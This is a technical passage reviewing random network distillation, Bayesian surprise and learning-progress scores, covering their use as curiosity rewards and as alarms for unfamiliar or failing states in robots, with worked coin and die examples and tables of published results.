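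Once the RND agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, walked in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls". They suggest that these dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rarer in the agent's experience than safer ones.

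Although this tendency is a nuisance in exploration, it is partly useful in an alarm, because near-accidents are also rare in the normal runs of a well-behaved robot. But the score depends on rarity, so a harmless event that is equally rare may score just as high. In one recorded game, the reward rose when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy, even though this had happened several times before. It rose much more when the agent picked up a torch for the first time.

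### RND as a hidden ensemble

The score can also be read as the disagreement among the models in an ensemble. Burda and colleagues start from the random priors described earlier, in which each model is the sum of a fixed random network and a trained one. If every outcome in the data is zero, the trained network has to cancel the fixed one by copying it with the sign reversed. Each number in RND's output then acts like one model in an ensemble, and the mean squared error estimates the variance of the ensemble's predictions.

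In Bayesian linear regression with known noise, uncertainty about a new input depends only on which inputs the model was trained on, not on their outcomes. An ensemble trained to predict zero for every input can therefore estimate this uncertainty as well as one trained on any other outcomes.

In 2018, the link between RND's error and the variance of an ensemble was an analogy. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves an exact version for infinitely wide networks, where half the mean squared error of an RND network with K outputs has the same probability distribution as the variance among K + 1 separately trained networks.

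The factor of one half arises because RND's error has two sources of randomness. In the earlier linear example, an ensemble's disagreement about the new tile was α², the variance of the one starting weight that training never changed. In RND, the predictor and the target each have their own random value for that weight. The error is the difference between the two values, and its expected square is 2α².

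This example also shows an advantage of RND over ensembles, for which normal runs provide little information about the right threshold. In linear RND, the errors on familiar and new inputs both come from the same random starting weights. If the designer doubles those weights, all scores quadruple, and so does a threshold set on normal runs.

RND also gives the effect of a large ensemble with little extra compute, because its outputs share most of the network yet behave independently in the infinite-width limit. With a single output, the squared error on a new input falls below a tenth of its expected value about 25% of the time by chance. With four outputs this happens 1.8% of the time, the same rate as with five separate models, and with 512 it practically never happens.

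Zanger and colleagues also ask when the error matches a true Bayesian answer. In ordinary RND, one function describes how the initial errors at different inputs are related, and another describes how training on one input changes the prediction at another. The Bayesian formula uses a single function for both. Zanger and colleagues make the two functions equal by computing the target from the predictor's initial gradients and a second set of random weights. Each output's error is then a random draw from the Bayesian distribution of possible predictions, minus that distribution's mean.

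The numerical test used small networks, ten training points and 5,000 test points. The gap between RND's errors and the variance of a 512-model ensemble shrank markedly as the networks became wider, even at practical widths. But the proofs assume networks that don't learn new features, training on the whole dataset at once in infinitely small steps, and data that don't change. It is not yet known whether the results carry over to ordinary networks, or to an agent whose data change as it explores.

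Even where the equivalence is exact, it covers only ensembles whose models train on the same data and differ in their starting weights. Jain and Bates also count the disagreement caused by resampling noisy data, which RND leaves out because its task has no noisy outcomes. RND measures whether the agent has seen an input before, so its error can be low while the agent is still uncertain about what will happen next. After ten rolls of a new die, for example, the predictor's error on the images may already be low, although the variance of an estimate of the average roll is still about 0.29.

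The difference is larger for a robot trained in thousands of simulated worlds, each with its own hidden friction. The predictor has been trained on the floor thousands of times, so the score is low even though the friction of this particular floor is still unknown.

### Alarms for robots

Recent uses of RND as an alarm mostly monitor robots that learned by imitating human demonstrations. The goal is to detect failures rather than unfamiliar states. If the detector flags a successful run with an unfamiliar object, these studies count it as a false alarm, even though an alarm for unfamiliar states should flag that run.

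Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, apply RND to the compressed codes that the robot's policy computes from its camera images. Their target has four layers and the predictor six, to make sure that the predictor can learn the target on familiar data. They train it on successful runs only, 50 for each simulated task and ten for each real one. Across five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair, RND gave these results on its own and in combination with a second score, which measures how scattered the policy's possible actions are:

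| Detector | Failures flagged | Successes left alone | Average time of the alarm, as a share of the longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| RND alone | 89% | 45% | 18% |
| RND and scattered actions, both required | 92% | 65% | 30% |

RND gave early warnings but flagged more than half of the successful runs. This may have causes other than random noise. About 70% of the test runs took place in deliberately altered settings, such as with blocks of a different size, and some of these runs succeeded. Römer and colleagues also used the same runs to train the predictor and set the threshold. A predictor makes smaller errors on its own training data, so a threshold set this way is likely to be too low.

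Raising an alarm only when both scores are high reduces alarms about changes that the policy can handle. This rule would be dangerous for Alice's robot, because a policy can be entirely confident about driving into lava. The combined detector would then raise no alarm, however strange the lava looked.

The clearest evidence about noise comes from Römer and colleagues, who also tried RND on raw images and found that it performed significantly worse than on the policy's codes. They argue that RND can't separate visual noise from features that matter to the task, whereas the policy's encoder has learned to drop irrelevant details. The static screen would accordingly be harmless if the encoder gave every frame the same code, but the encoder may also drop the color of a new tile.

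RND can also score actions. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and can't test new actions, so it needs to recognize actions that the record doesn't cover. The ReDiffuser method trains RND on recorded trajectories and uses it to pick the candidate plan that looks most reliable. When Römer and colleagues adapted ReDiffuser into a failure alarm, it flagged only 43% of failures and raised no alarm on 80% of successes. This may be because an imitation policy can produce familiar-looking actions even when they are wrong for the situation.

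In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) give RND both the observation and the planned actions, and use a threshold that changes during a run. In simulation, RND was among the three most accurate scores in 10 of 16 comparisons and the best in two. On real robots, it was in the top three in 8 of 12 comparisons but never the best. Xu and colleagues noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple readings, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. A detector that does this could miss a new object that is clearly visible in the images.

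They also changed the real tasks, for instance by giving the robot a green towel when it had trained only with white and gray ones. With thresholds set on familiar runs, most of the methods they tested got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues treat this as excessive caution and suggest setting a new threshold from successful runs in the new setting. But a detector meant to flag unfamiliar states should flag the green towel, and the new threshold would stop it from doing so.

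Both groups set their thresholds by conformal prediction. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses an especially simple form, which records the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and sets the threshold at the largest of these 19 scores. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time.

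The guarantee would hold even with a screen of static in the room, as long as the screen was there during calibration. The threshold would be above the highest score the static produced, so a new tile would have to score higher than the static to set off the alarm.

Huang and colleagues tested RND as a rival to their own detector on four surgical tasks, two in simulation and two on a real robot. Their detector is outcome-based. It uses a world model to judge whether the camera image a few steps later is plausible, given the earlier images and the robot's commands. With a camera on the robot's wrist, both detectors gave false alarms in 2.5% of successful runs, but RND caught 42.2% of the failures and the world-model detector 95.6%. Some of the individual results show where the difference comes from:

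| What went wrong | Caught by RND | Caught by the world-model detector |
|---|---|---|
| A stray needle appeared in the scene | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| The robot lost its grip on the tissue | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blood droplets and blur covered the images | 28 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| The robot's movements didn't match its commands | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| The needle slipped | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
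| The camera kept repeating old frames | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The last three rows are practical versions of the swapped die, because each image is familiar and only the sequence is wrong. A frozen camera shows only images that looked normal when it recorded them, and a slipping needle probably passes through positions that the predictor has seen in other runs.

The blood is more worrying because it does change the images, yet RND missed it in 12 of 40 runs. Another input-based detector in the same study used the same image features plus the robot's joint readings and caught the blood in all 40. So the blood probably did change the features, but RND's score didn't rise far enough above the threshold.

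## Bayesian surprise

Random network distillation misses the swapped die because its score depends only on the current image, and every image of a six is familiar. Bayesian surprise takes the outcome into account. Unlike prediction error, it measures how far an observation moves the model's beliefs, so an outcome scores high only if the model learns from it.

The definition comes from research on human attention. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, describe an observer who gives a probability to each of several hypotheses about the world. An observation D changes the probability of a hypothesis M from P(M) to P(M | D) according to Bayes' theorem. The surprise is the KL divergence from the old probabilities to the new:

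sum over M of P(M | D) × log [P(M | D) / P(M)].

Bayesian surprise is zero if an observation leaves every probability unchanged. To test whether surprise attracts people's gaze, Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. About 72% of their gaze shifts went to places that were more surprising than average, and surprise predicted the shifts better than five other measures, including motion and local entropy. A stream of randomly colored pixels kept exciting simple feature detectors but soon stopped being surprising.

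*A Computational Theory of Surprise* (Baldi, 2002) uses Bayesian surprise to explain why TV static is boring even though each frame carries more Shannon information than a frame of any ordinary program. Static is very surprising when it first appears because the viewer expected a picture. A few seconds later the viewer expects random pixels, and further frames don't change that expectation.

### A coin of unknown bias

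Suppose a model assigns equal density to every possible value, from 0 to 1, of x, a coin's probability of heads. After one head, Bayes' theorem changes the density from 1 everywhere to 2x. The KL divergence is the average of ln 2x under the new density, which is ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A tail gives the same figure.

After 100 flips, 50 of them heads, one more flip gives 0.005 nats of Bayesian surprise. Its Shannon surprise is still 1 bit, or 0.693 nats, as on the first flip. *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* expresses Shannon surprise as Bayesian surprise plus a remainder, which is the average Shannon surprise the same outcome would have under the updated beliefs. The two terms are 0.193 and 0.5 nats on the first flip, and 0.005 and 0.688 nats after 100 flips, when almost all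 of the surprise is due to chance.

The direction of the divergence affects the surprise values for the first few flips. Baldi measured it from the new beliefs to the old, which gives 0.307 nats for the first flip. The two directions give increasingly similar values as each observation changes the beliefs less, and in both, the surprise after N flips is roughly proportional to 1/N.

Expected information gain, which ensemble disagreement is used to estimate, is the average Bayesian surprise over the model's predicted outcomes. A detector can compute it before the step, so it is an input-based score, unlike Bayesian surprise, which is outcome-based. For the first flip, the expected and actual values are the same because heads and tails are equally informative. They differ once the model assigns one outcome a higher probability than the other. If the first ten flips are all heads, the expected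 gain from the next flip is 0.035 nats, but the actual gain is 0.004 nats for another head and 0.38 nats for a tail.

### A swap that the model doesn't expect

Suppose someone replaces the coin with a two-headed one after those 100 balanced flips. The first head gives 0.0049 nats, the same as a head from the old coin. The tenth gives 0.0038, slightly less than the 0.0045 a fair coin would give by then. The model assumes that every flip comes from the same coin, so each head is just one more result added to a long record.

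The same happens with the swapped die. If the model has seen each face 100 times, any roll produces about 0.004 nats of Bayesian surprise, and after the swap each six produces slightly less than the one before. An alarm that scores one roll at a time therefore never fires, even though Bayesian surprise, unlike random network distillation, uses the outcome.

A change in the opposite direction is easy to detect. After 100 heads from a two-headed coin, another head gives 0.00005 nats of surprise and the first tail gives 0.42. A long record makes the model insensitive to outcomes that are ordinary under it, such as a six under a model of a fair die.

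One remedy is to compare the beliefs before and after a whole run. Ten heads from the two-headed coin move the beliefs by 0.41 nats, about ten times the average for ten flips of the fair coin. The surprises from the ten individual flips add up to only 0.043 nats. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so the divergences for ten small steps in the same direction add up to far less than the divergence for one step covering the same distance.

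The other remedy is to include a swap among the hypotheses. Suppose that before the run of sixes, the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the possibility that someone has just substituted a die that always shows six:

| Sixes in a row | Probability of a swap | Bayesian surprise of the latest roll (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 18% | 0.16 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.38 |
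| 5 | 89% | 0.25 |
| 6 | 98% | 0.06 |

This gives the short delay that the test case requires, and the surprise then fades because the model now gives the swap a high probability. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) similarly describes a coincidence as an event that fits an alternative explanation better than the current one, while the alternative still has too little support. The second and third sixes are coincidences in this sense. But the designer has to anticipate the swap, and the model has to allow for one at any time. Otherwise, a single earlier roll of two would rule out a die that always shows six.

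Bayesian surprise can be zero for an event that no hypothesis covers. Itti and Baldi discuss a strong outlier, an observation that is extremely improbable under both of two competing hypotheses. It doesn't help decide between them, so its Bayesian surprise is small, and Itti and Baldi regard an alarm about it as a false positive. That may be right for directing attention, but a safety alarm probably should react if a die comes to rest on one edge, even if this is equally unlikely for a fair die and a loaded one.

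### Noise and familiarity

For a number with normally distributed noise, the formula shows what Bayesian surprise adds to prediction error. Suppose the model knows the standard deviation of the noise, σ, and predicts the average, f, of N earlier readings. A new reading y then has a surprise of roughly

(y − f)² / 2Nσ².

Bayesian surprise here is the squared error divided by the noise variance, as in the earlier correction, and by twice the number of earlier readings. Noisy and quiet states therefore become unsurprising equally fast. An ordinary reading gives about 0.05 nats in a state with ten earlier readings and 0.0005 in one with a thousand.

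The division by N is also a weakness. A fault that shifts the reading by 20 standard deviations scores 0.2 nats after 1,000 readings but only 0.002 after 100,000, which is less than an ordinary reading scores in the state seen ten times. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Information Surprise*, call a model that responds this weakly "stubborn". Their example is the J particle, which lived much longer than other particles of its class. A single observation of it would hardly have changed an ideal Bayesian's beliefs about particle lifetimes, so its Bayesian surprise would have been small.

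Bayesian surprise can detect an unfamiliar state even when the prediction error is zero. Suppose the robot steps onto the new tile, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model's uncertainty about the tile's average effect has a standard deviation of 1. If the outcome exactly matches the prediction, an alarm based on prediction error misses the tile, but the Bayesian surprise is 1.8 nats because the model has become much more certain about that effect. This works only if the model was uncertain about the tile beforehand, and the alarm still comes after the step unless seeing the tile has already changed the model's beliefs.

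How long a screen of static stays surprising depends on how much the model has to learn. If the model's assumptions are right, its average surprise after n observations is about d/(2n) nats, where d is the number of quantities it has to estimate. A model that treats the 100 pixels as separate coins falls below 0.01 nats per frame after 5,000 frames, or about four minutes at 20 frames per second. A model that allows each pixel to depend on all 100 pixels of the previous frame has 10,100 weights to learn and needs seven hours to reach the same level. Once it has learned the static, the simpler model would not react if the screen went black, because it assigns black and white equal probability at each pixel and an all-black frame changes its estimates as little as any other.

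In the weather case, rare outcomes score higher than common ones even when the model estimates their probabilities accurately. With a 20% chance of rain, a wet day has a surprise of about 2/N nats after N similar mornings, compared with about 0.13/N for a dry day. The wet day's score falls to 0.01 after 200 similar mornings. With 50 equally common kinds of morning, that takes 10,000 days (27 years), whereas the ensemble needed 800 days to reach its own threshold of 0.01. The two scores have different units, so the designer could choose a higher threshold for Bayesian surprise, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar states.

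### Beliefs about a network's weights

A neural network may have millions of unknown weights, which makes exact Bayesian updating infeasible. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses a Bayesian neural network as its world model, with a normal distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Training chooses the means and standard deviations by variational inference, which fits a simple distribution as closely as possible to the beliefs that Bayes' theorem would give.

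To score a transition, the method makes a trial update of the beliefs on that transition alone and measures how far they move. If a weight's mean and standard deviation change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, its contribution is

ln(σ/σ′) + [σ′² + (μ′ − μ)²] / 2σ² − 1/2,

and the score is the sum over all weights. Houthooft and colleagues keep the cost down by approximating the update with a single step. They then leave the model as it was and retrain it at regular intervals on stored experience.

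The trial update lets the method work with a frozen model, since a detector can compute the change and then discard it. A new tile would then keep setting off the alarm however often the robot encountered it, while a die that was familiar from training would keep its low score. However, the detector must compute an extra update at every step.

Houthooft and colleagues also divide each score by a typical value from recent runs, to compare how informative different transitions are. This suits a curious agent better than a detector, because it would bring ordinary scores back up to around one when everything is familiar. A detector should divide by a fixed value from training instead.

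They illustrated the score by fitting a network to a simple curve and adding data from outside the training range just before the 10,000th round of training. The divergence rose sharply and then faded as the network learned the new data. In three control tasks with rare rewards, an agent that used the score as a curiosity reward reached the goal in most runs. Agents that explored at random almost never reached it, and a reward for prediction error also worked badly. None of these tests included a noisy TV.

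The result depends on how well the network represents its uncertainty. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference (2017)* replaced the independent weight distributions with one that captures some of the dependence between weights, and exploration improved considerably on all three tasks in its comparison. The result also depends on the assumed noise. In the formula for a noisy number, assuming a tenth of the true standard deviation multiplies the surprise by 100, so the surprise from an ordinary reading would take 5,000 visits instead of 50 to fall to 0.01 nats.

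### Beliefs about a code

*Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2021) avoids the extra update by measuring the change in beliefs about each step's latent code, a short list of numbers containing what the world model needs to reconstruct the next state. One network, the prior, predicts the code's distribution from the current state and action. A second network, the posterior, estimates the distribution again using the actual next state. The score is the KL divergence from the first distribution to the second, and computing it takes only one pass through each network.

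They tested it on a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They added a noisy TV in miniature, a single number that jumped at random whenever the agent used an extra action. In one version the car froze while the agent did so, and in the other it kept rolling without power. The table gives the average share of the car's possible positions and speeds that each agent explored:

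| Curiosity reward | No noise | Noise, car frozen | Noise, car rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise about the code | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| Surprise about the weights (VIME) | 90% | 69% | 84% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 69% | 77% |
| Random network distillation | 67% | 31% | 28% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 92% | 29% | 17% |
| None (random actions) | 15% | 12% | 13% |

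Noise affected both kinds of Bayesian surprise far less than it affected prediction error. Mazzaglia and colleagues also ran a version of the handwritten-digit test described earlier. After training, surprise about the code and ensemble disagreement gave nearly equal rewards for the predictable and the random transitions, while prediction error and random network distillation still gave higher rewards for the random ones. However, rewards can be equal without having faded to zero, and they must fade for an alarm to work.

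### Two quantities with one name

Surprise about the weights fades as rolls of a die accumulate, because the weights describe how the die works in general and the model's estimates of them settle. Surprise about the code persists, because the code describes the latest roll, which the model can't predict with certainty however well it has learned the die.

A perfect model gives each of six codes a probability of one sixth before the roll and is certain of one of them afterwards. The KL divergence is therefore ln 6, or 1.79 nats (2.58 bits), on every roll, which equals the Shannon surprise. The earlier split gives the same answer, because once the code identifies the face, no uncertainty about the image remains and all of the Shannon surprise counts as Bayesian surprise. If the model is frozen, a six from the swapped die also gives ln 6. This score measures chance as well as ignorance, so the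 noisy-TV problem returns.

That seems to contradict the results with the car. A likely explanation is that the encoder left the noise out. The training loss falls as the reconstruction becomes more accurate, but rises with every nat by which the posterior differs from the prior. Suppose the reconstruction loss is half the squared error, as it is, up to a constant, for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each nat adds one unit to the loss. Recording whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive or negative would add 0.69 to the loss and reduce the reconstruction loss by only 0.125. The best code therefore leaves the number out, and the surprise is zero.

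The saving would be larger for a full camera image in which the faces of a die differ in many pixels, so the code would probably record the face. Whether this score ignores a noisy TV thus depends on how much of the image the noise affects and how strictly training penalizes long codes. The same penalty could make the code omit a small but important change, such as a slight difference in the color of a tile.

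The advantage of the second quantity is that a frozen world model can compute it without being updated, and many world models already produce both distributions. Zollicoffer and colleagues compare these distributions in their detector for unfamiliar states and cite Itti and Baldi for the idea.

In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) use a related score to decide which moments a robot should store in its long-term memory. A pretrained video network turns the latest frames into a code of 1,024 numbers. The system fits a normal distribution to each number over the last 64 codes and measures how far the new code lies from the average, in standard deviations. They call this Bayesian surprise because it tracks how much the new code will change the fitted distribution, but they show that in their model it is equivalent to Shannon surprise, apart from a term that doesn't depend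 on the new code.

The fixed window causes this overlap. In the formula for a noisy number, surprise fades because N keeps growing. If the model stores only the last 64 codes, N stays at 64 and a familiar source of noise never becomes less surprising. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* reports a similar overlap for a model that compares each moment of a sound with a short stretch before it. The model's two kinds of surprise usually had a correlation above 0.9.

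Gorlo and colleagues rely on the video network to remove noise such as leaves rustling in the wind, and on a threshold that adapts to the usual level of the score. The system stored 1.7% of frames, and a language model that used them correctly answered 79.6% of questions about the robot's experience, compared with 76.1% when the system stored the same number at random or at regular intervals. These results show that the score picks out useful moments, but they don't test whether it distinguishes unfamiliar states from random ones.

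### Mutual Information Surprise

Wang and colleagues argue that both Shannon and Bayesian surprise are misleading because they score one observation at a time. They review two attempts to make Bayesian surprise more responsive when a model's beliefs are already firm. Confidence-corrected surprise compares the model's current beliefs with those of an untrained model that has seen only the latest observation. Bayes factor surprise takes the probability an untrained model would have assigned to the observation and divides it by the probability the trained model assigned.

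Neither confidence-corrected surprise nor Bayes factor surprise helps with the coin, because a single head is not evidence that the coin has been swapped. After 100 balanced flips, confidence-corrected surprise is about 1.6 nats for both heads and tails, and it grows as the model becomes more certain that the coin is fair. Bayes factor surprise is 1 for both, since an untrained model and a trained one both give heads a probability of one half.

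Wang and colleagues instead measure how well a system's inputs predict its outputs. Their Mutual Information Surprise is the change in the estimated mutual information between input and output after m new observations:

estimate from all n + m observations − estimate from the first n.

Their test raises an alarm if this change leaves the range

ln[(n + m)/n] ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) × ln(n + m)/(n + m),

where ρ is the accepted probability of a false alarm. A value above the range suggests that the system has suddenly begun to learn more, and a value below it suggests that learning has stalled or the outputs have become noisier. The test needs at least two new observations.

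They tried it in six simulations. The basic rule was that the output is the last digit of the input, and each simulation began with 100 inputs between 0 and 30:

| What changed | Mutual Information Surprise |
|---|---|
| New inputs from 30 to 100, same rule | Stayed within the range |
| The same input, 7, one hundred times | Fell below it |
| New inputs from 30 to 100, outputs replaced by random digits | Fell below it |
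| New inputs up to 500, each far from all earlier ones | Rose above it |
| Random outputs at first, then the rule | Rose above it |
| New inputs above 30 with outputs from −10 to −1 | Rose above it |

Each result matched the prediction. The single-observation scores fell when the same input was repeated, but in the other simulations they mostly fluctuated with no clear pattern. The comparison is weaker evidence against Bayesian surprise than it seems. Wang and colleagues computed Bayesian surprise as the change in a Gaussian process's predictions. Their Gaussian process assumed a smooth curve, but the rule drops from 9 to 0 at every multiple of ten, and this mismatch may explain some of the erratic scores. The range also assumes far more possible outputs than observations, so Wang and colleagues had to adjust it for the simulations, which had only ten or twenty possible outputs.

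In a larger test, ten moving sensors mapped simulated pollution while new sources kept appearing. Wang and colleagues used their measure to adjust where the sensors sampled and which old data the model kept. This reduced the average error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling method. For sensors guided by Bayesian surprise, the error fell from 2.79 to 0.87, whereas raising the number of samples from 10 to 25 per frame reduced it only to 2.72. This is good evidence for looking at many observations together when the world keeps changing, but it isn't evidence about alarms for unfamiliar states, because the measure has a different purpose.

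The first two simulations show the difference. New inputs that follow the old rule are not supposed to set off the alarm, so a new tile that behaves like the old ones would pass unnoticed. But a robot that repeats one familiar action a hundred times could set it off. Swapping a fair die for one that always shows six is also a problem, because neither roll depends on any input the robot can measure. The true mutual information is therefore zero before and after the swap, and Wang and colleagues define a system as well regulated as long as its mutual information stays the same.

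## Learning progress

Bayesian surprise is hard to compute for a large network. Learning progress, the fall in prediction error from one round of training to the next, is a simpler score that needs only the model's errors. The error on the familiar die stays at about 2.92, so its score is zero. A new tile has a positive score until the model has learned how it behaves.

### From errors to improvements

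Schmidhuber's 1991 system rewarded improvement instead of error. A second module learned how large the world model's error usually was in each situation, and the agent's reward was the change in that estimate after each experience. In the artificial world of 100 states, the error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent soon concentrated on states where the model could still improve.

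For learning progress to work as a reward, increases in prediction error have to count as much as decreases. If the error goes from 5 to 4, up to 4.5 and then down to 3, the rewards are 1, −0.5 and 1.5, which add up to 2, the total improvement. An agent watching static therefore can't get more total reward than the little its model can learn about static, because chance drops and rises in the error cancel out. If the designer replaced the negative rewards with zero, the agent would keep getting reward from the chance drops forever.

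A fair measure of learning progress also uses outcomes that neither version of the model has trained on. Suppose a model predicts a die's average and moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each roll. Its squared error on that same roll always falls by 19%, even if the model is no better at predicting the next one. This false progress is the squared error multiplied by a constant, so it brings back the noisy TV problem.

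The comparison is harder when a robot can switch between activities. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that a robot can appear to make progress by switching from a hard task to an easy one. If it turns from the die to a quiet task with an error of 0.01, its recent error falls by 2.91 although it has learned nothing. A detector that tracked only the recent error would count this switch as learning.

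Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity splits the space of observations and actions into regions and keeps a separate predictor and list of errors for each. Progress in a region is the average of about 25 squared errors minus the average of an equally long stretch that starts 15 readings later. With normal noise of variance 1, this averaging reduces the standard deviation of the difference from 2, for two single squared errors, to about 0.3. A real robot on a baby's play mat first spent its time on things that were easy to learn, then moved on to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing. But a region needs about 40 readings before it has a full score, which is a long time to spend in an unfamiliar state.

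### The cost of old models

The direct way to measure progress is to keep an old copy of the model and compare both copies on the same observation. Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, explain why researchers thought this impractical. To compare the current model with the one from several updates ago, the agent has to store every version in between, and they considered more than three versions unworkable for deep networks. With such a short gap, the agent may give up on something difficult before its model has had time to improve. A representative set of test cases would be a better measure, but running it at every step is too slow, and nobody has such a set for an unexplored world. Another obstacle, according to *Subjective functions* (2025), is that errors in sensory space can be very noisy.

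Kim and colleagues' solution, γ-Progress, needs only one old copy of the model. After each update, the old copy's weights move 0.05% of the way towards the current model's, so the copy lags about 2,000 updates behind. The score is the old copy's error minus the current model's error.

The test used a virtual room where a curious agent chose which of several objects to watch. Some stood still or moved back and forth, others moved at random, and one behaved like an animal or person, for example by playing peekaboo. For seven of the eight lifelike behaviors, the agent's model learned from fewer observations than the model of any rival agent, including those using ensemble disagreement and RND. However, the agent received the objects' positions instead of images, and the error bars cover only the best five of ten runs.

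Testing both copies on the same observation also removes most of the noise. Once the model has settled, both copies predict about 3.5 for the familiar die, so they make nearly the same error on each roll and the score stays close to zero.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues do without the old copy. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), trains a second network to predict the errors that the previous version of the world model would have made. It works like this:

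1. The world model, which they call the dynamics model, predicts the next observation from the current observation and action.
2. After the step, the agent computes the logarithm of the mean squared error. It stores this number, together with the observation and action, in a queue of fixed length (100 entries in their maze experiment and 128 in Atari games).
3. The second network, the error model, predicts from the same observation and action what the previous dynamics model's log error would have been.
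4. The score is the error model's prediction minus the current dynamics model's actual log error. It stays at zero until the queue is full.
5. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train. The dynamics model learns from the stored transitions and the error model from the queue. The errors in the queue date from before this update, so the error model stays one version behind.

Because it uses the logarithm of the error, the score measures relative progress. If an update halves the squared error, the score is ln 2, or 0.69, whether the error fell from 4 to 2 or from 0.04 to 0.02. In a familiar noisy state, the error model learns to predict the usual log error, and the dynamics model's log error stays at that level on average, so the score averages zero.

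This design brings back some of the noise that γ-Progress removes. The error model predicts an average error, but that prediction is compared with the error from a single outcome. When the die lands on three or four, close to the predicted 3.5, the actual error is unusually small and the score is positive, as if the model had improved.

### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues relate their score to information gain, the Bayesian surprise of a whole dataset. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D for the data. They define the score as

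r = average of log MSE(θ) over the prior − log MSE(θ_D),

where MSE is the mean squared error on D and θ_D is the trained model. Their theorem makes two main assumptions. The log-likelihood of the data must equal −c log MSE(θ) plus a constant, where c is positive, so the parameters matter only through the error. And the trained model must fit the data at least as well as the posterior does on average, which is always true of the best-fitting model. Then

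r ≥ information gain / c.

For n independent readings with normal noise whose variance equals the model's error, c is n/2. The score is also zero whenever the information gain is zero, and the converse is true if different errors always give different likelihoods.

Multiplied by c, the score is the trained model's log-likelihood minus the prior average of the log-likelihood. By assumption, the trained model's log-likelihood is at least the posterior average. The prior average is at most log p(D), because the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average. The score times c is therefore at least the posterior average minus log p(D), which is the information gain.

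Hou and colleagues describe the score as a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but a lower bound doesn't make it one. Suppose c = 1 and the model has only two possible settings:

| Prior probability of the better setting | How much better it fits (likelihood ratio) | Score | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 3.45 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 20 | 2.70 | 1.00 |

The second dataset is more informative but gets the lower score. A high score can therefore come with little information gain, although a low score limits how large the gain can be.

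A second theorem is meant to show that the error model is necessary, because comparing the trained model with one particular earlier model can give a negative score even when the information gain is positive. The counterexample requires the earlier model to fit the data better than the trained one, which can't happen if the trained model is the best-fitting one, as Hou and colleagues recommend. Both theorems also concern the average error on a whole dataset, while the algorithm scores one outcome at a time.

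### Tests with and without noise

In the first experiment, the handwritten-digit test described earlier, LPM gave similar scores to the predictable and the random transitions from the beginning, and both scores settled at zero after about 150 training steps. Aleatoric mapping agents (AMA), which subtract the predicted noise, needed about 400 steps and scored the two kinds differently in the meantime. A third method, EDT, which rewards observations that are far from everything earlier in the same episode, gave higher scores to the random digits throughout the test.

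The second test used a three-room maze with 2,176 states, which the agent saw as color images. In one version a wall displayed random pixels, and in another the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Averaged over ten runs, LPM explored 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method in each case. Hou and colleagues report that LPM also did best in the maze without noise, but by their own figures EDT did slightly better, exploring 1,276 states to LPM's roughly 1,269, a number inferred from LPM's overall average of 1,347.6. Oddly, LPM explored more states with noise than without.

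The third test was a version of the car in the valley, with an extra action that froze the car and produced random observations. The table gives the average share of positions and speeds that each agent explored in five runs:

| Method | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| EDT | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
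| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| AMA | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| EME (another distance-based bonus) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Prediction error with inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced LPM's performance the least, but four methods beat it when there was no noise. With noise, LPM led the ensemble by only six percentage points, and that lead is uncertain because LPM's runs varied by about 15 points.

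The Atari tests covered *Space Invaders*, *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Up'n Down*, each with and without idle actions that replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM scored highest in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its game score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. EME scored highest in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell to zero with noise. In a grid world with lava, where too much curiosity can kill the agent, LPM did about as well as prediction error with inverse-dynamics features, and both clearly beat the other methods.

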